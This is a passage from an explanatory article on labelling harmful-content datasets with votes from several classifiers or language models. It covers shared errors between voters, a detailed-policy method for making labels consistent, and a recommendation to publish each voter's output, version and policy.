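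A builder could instead measure shared errors separately for each kind of content, such as counter-speech or posts in a particular language, and recheck agreements only where the risk is high. The voters in the blind-spot example would easily exceed Zhou and Lin's thresholds, since their misses had a correlation of 0.44 and all three missed the same harmful item about 13 times as often as independent voters would. But the builder would first need harmful examples found without using the voters.

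### Starting from the policy

These methods compare votes with the truth under some policy, so the policy has to be clear. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, treat disagreement between models as a sign that the policy is incomplete. At the technology company Cisco, they developed this procedure:

1. Write a detailed document for each category of harm, with definitions, exceptions and worked examples. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long.
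2. Have language models from different companies label conversations using the document.
3. Trace each disagreement to the passage that caused it, and have an AI system draft a change.
4. Let a person accept, change or reject the draft, then run the test again.

Each category has two labels, one for whether the user is trying to cause harm and one for whether harmful material appears in the conversation. This avoids the kind of mismatch that arose in CourtGuard's audit of ToxicChat.

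The models disagreed much less often when they had detailed documents. With a one-paragraph definition of harassment, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about the user's intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 WildChat conversations. With the full document, they disagreed in 0.4, a 57-fold reduction that was the largest in the study. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, three models and three people used the same document to judge non-violent crime. The models were not unanimous in 84 of every 1,000 cases, compared with 301 for the people.

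Human annotators sometimes disagreed on questions the document had already settled. It listed piracy as a non-violent crime, but three of the four annotators did not flag about 100 piracy cases, such as a request to download a copyrighted film for free. Other disagreements exposed gaps in the rules. One annotator flagged a request for an article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was grossly inflated, but the hate-speech document had no rule on genocide denial.

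The fall in disagreement partly reflects how rarely the models flagged anything. Under the harassment document, models should flag only unambiguous cases, and two models that flag almost nothing will almost always agree. In some categories, very few conversations were positive under the full document (as few as 16 for harassment). A measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as kappa, would better show how much consistency improved.

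To some extent, this method just moves the shared error into the models that read the policy. A clearer policy removes errors caused by vague wording, but not errors in how the models read it. If every model misses a coded insult, the models won't disagree, so the problem will go unnoticed however good the rule against such insults is. Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that models from the same company or generation may share biases that the comparison would not reveal.

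They use models from three companies to reduce this risk, but that may not help much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* also tested simple classifiers that judge claims from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

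A model can also mislabel conversations by correctly following a flawed document. The first harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures, and labels based on it missed 26 (65%) of the HarmBench conversations that people had called harassment. Of those 26, 17 were requests to make up damaging stories about named politicians, and all four annotators had called 23 harassment. Models that applied the exclusion correctly would have agreed with one another, so their agreement could not have shown that the exclusion was too broad. Later revisions raised the F1 from 0.47 to 0.65, but the labels still missed 48%.

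The method's advantage is that an auditor can compare a label with a written rule and say whether the model misread the rule or the rule is bad. A builder should still audit unanimous labels. The builder should also test whether labels change when a rule changes, as *PolicyShiftGuard* does with images.

### Publishing the votes

Whichever method a builder uses, later users can correct for its weaknesses only if they know how each label arose. A dataset labelled by vote should therefore include, for every item:

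- each voter's output, with its score and harm category if it gave them;
- each voter's exact version, the date of the vote, and any instructions or threshold;
- whether the final label came from a person, a vote or an earlier dataset;
- the policy that the label was meant to follow.

The builder should also publish the voting rule and the results of any human audit, separately for unanimous and split items.

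Keeping each classifier's vote allows analyses that are impossible with only a final "safe" or "unsafe" label. A counselling service could remove Llama Guard's flags for specialised advice and recalculate the labels. A researcher who collected human labels for a few hundred items could estimate the panel's effective number of votes. Anyone could check whether one classifier often disagrees with all the others on a particular kind of content, which might mean that it is unreliable or that it is the only one to recognise the harm. The builder has already collected the votes, and keeping them takes little extra storage.

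Version numbers matter most for hosted services. If a builder records only "OpenAI Moderation", a later researcher who gets different results will not know whether the service changed or the original labels contained a mistake.

A benchmark labelled by classifier votes should also exclude those classifiers from its rankings, along with any models trained on the votes or built from one of the classifiers. If their scores are still of interest, the benchmark's maintainers can list them separately and explain the connection.

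Published votes also let researchers score each voter against only the other voters' labels, which is a partial remedy. In the earlier three-voter example, each voter matched the majority on 84% of items, while an equally accurate outsider matched it on 73.8%. If the benchmark instead used only items on which the other two voters agreed, both would score 76.5%. This removes the advantage of voting for one's own answers but not the advantage of sharing the other voters' mistakes, so a human-labelled sample is still the better solution.

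### Uses that need fewer checks

Some uses of votes are safe with little or no auditing, because a wrong vote does limited damage or someone will notice it.

The clearest example is using classifier votes to choose which conversations people read first. If a person judges each conversation that the classifiers rate most likely to be harmful, a false flag wastes a minute of that person's time. Disagreements between classifiers are also useful for finding gaps in a policy. Neither use treats the votes as ground truth, although conversations that nobody reads may still contain harm that the classifiers missed.

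Classifier votes can also support rough comparisons without human labels. For example, the flag rates in WildChat and ShareChat are enough to conclude that ShareChat's user turns contain less of whatever the two classifiers detect, but not to estimate precisely how much of either dataset is harmful.

Training labels need less checking than test labels, provided that people label the test set independently and it covers the content that the voting classifiers are likely to get wrong. If a new guard model learns from the votes to flag every slur, a test set with plenty of counter-speech that quotes slurs will reveal the error. Hakimi and colleagues took this approach, training classifiers on labels from GPT-5.2 and testing them on human labels.

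Filtering a language model's training data needs more care, because an ordinary test of the finished model may not show that it was trained on too little African-American English. A builder can guard against this with little effort by having people read a random sample of the text marked for removal, including text that every classifier flagged, before deleting it.
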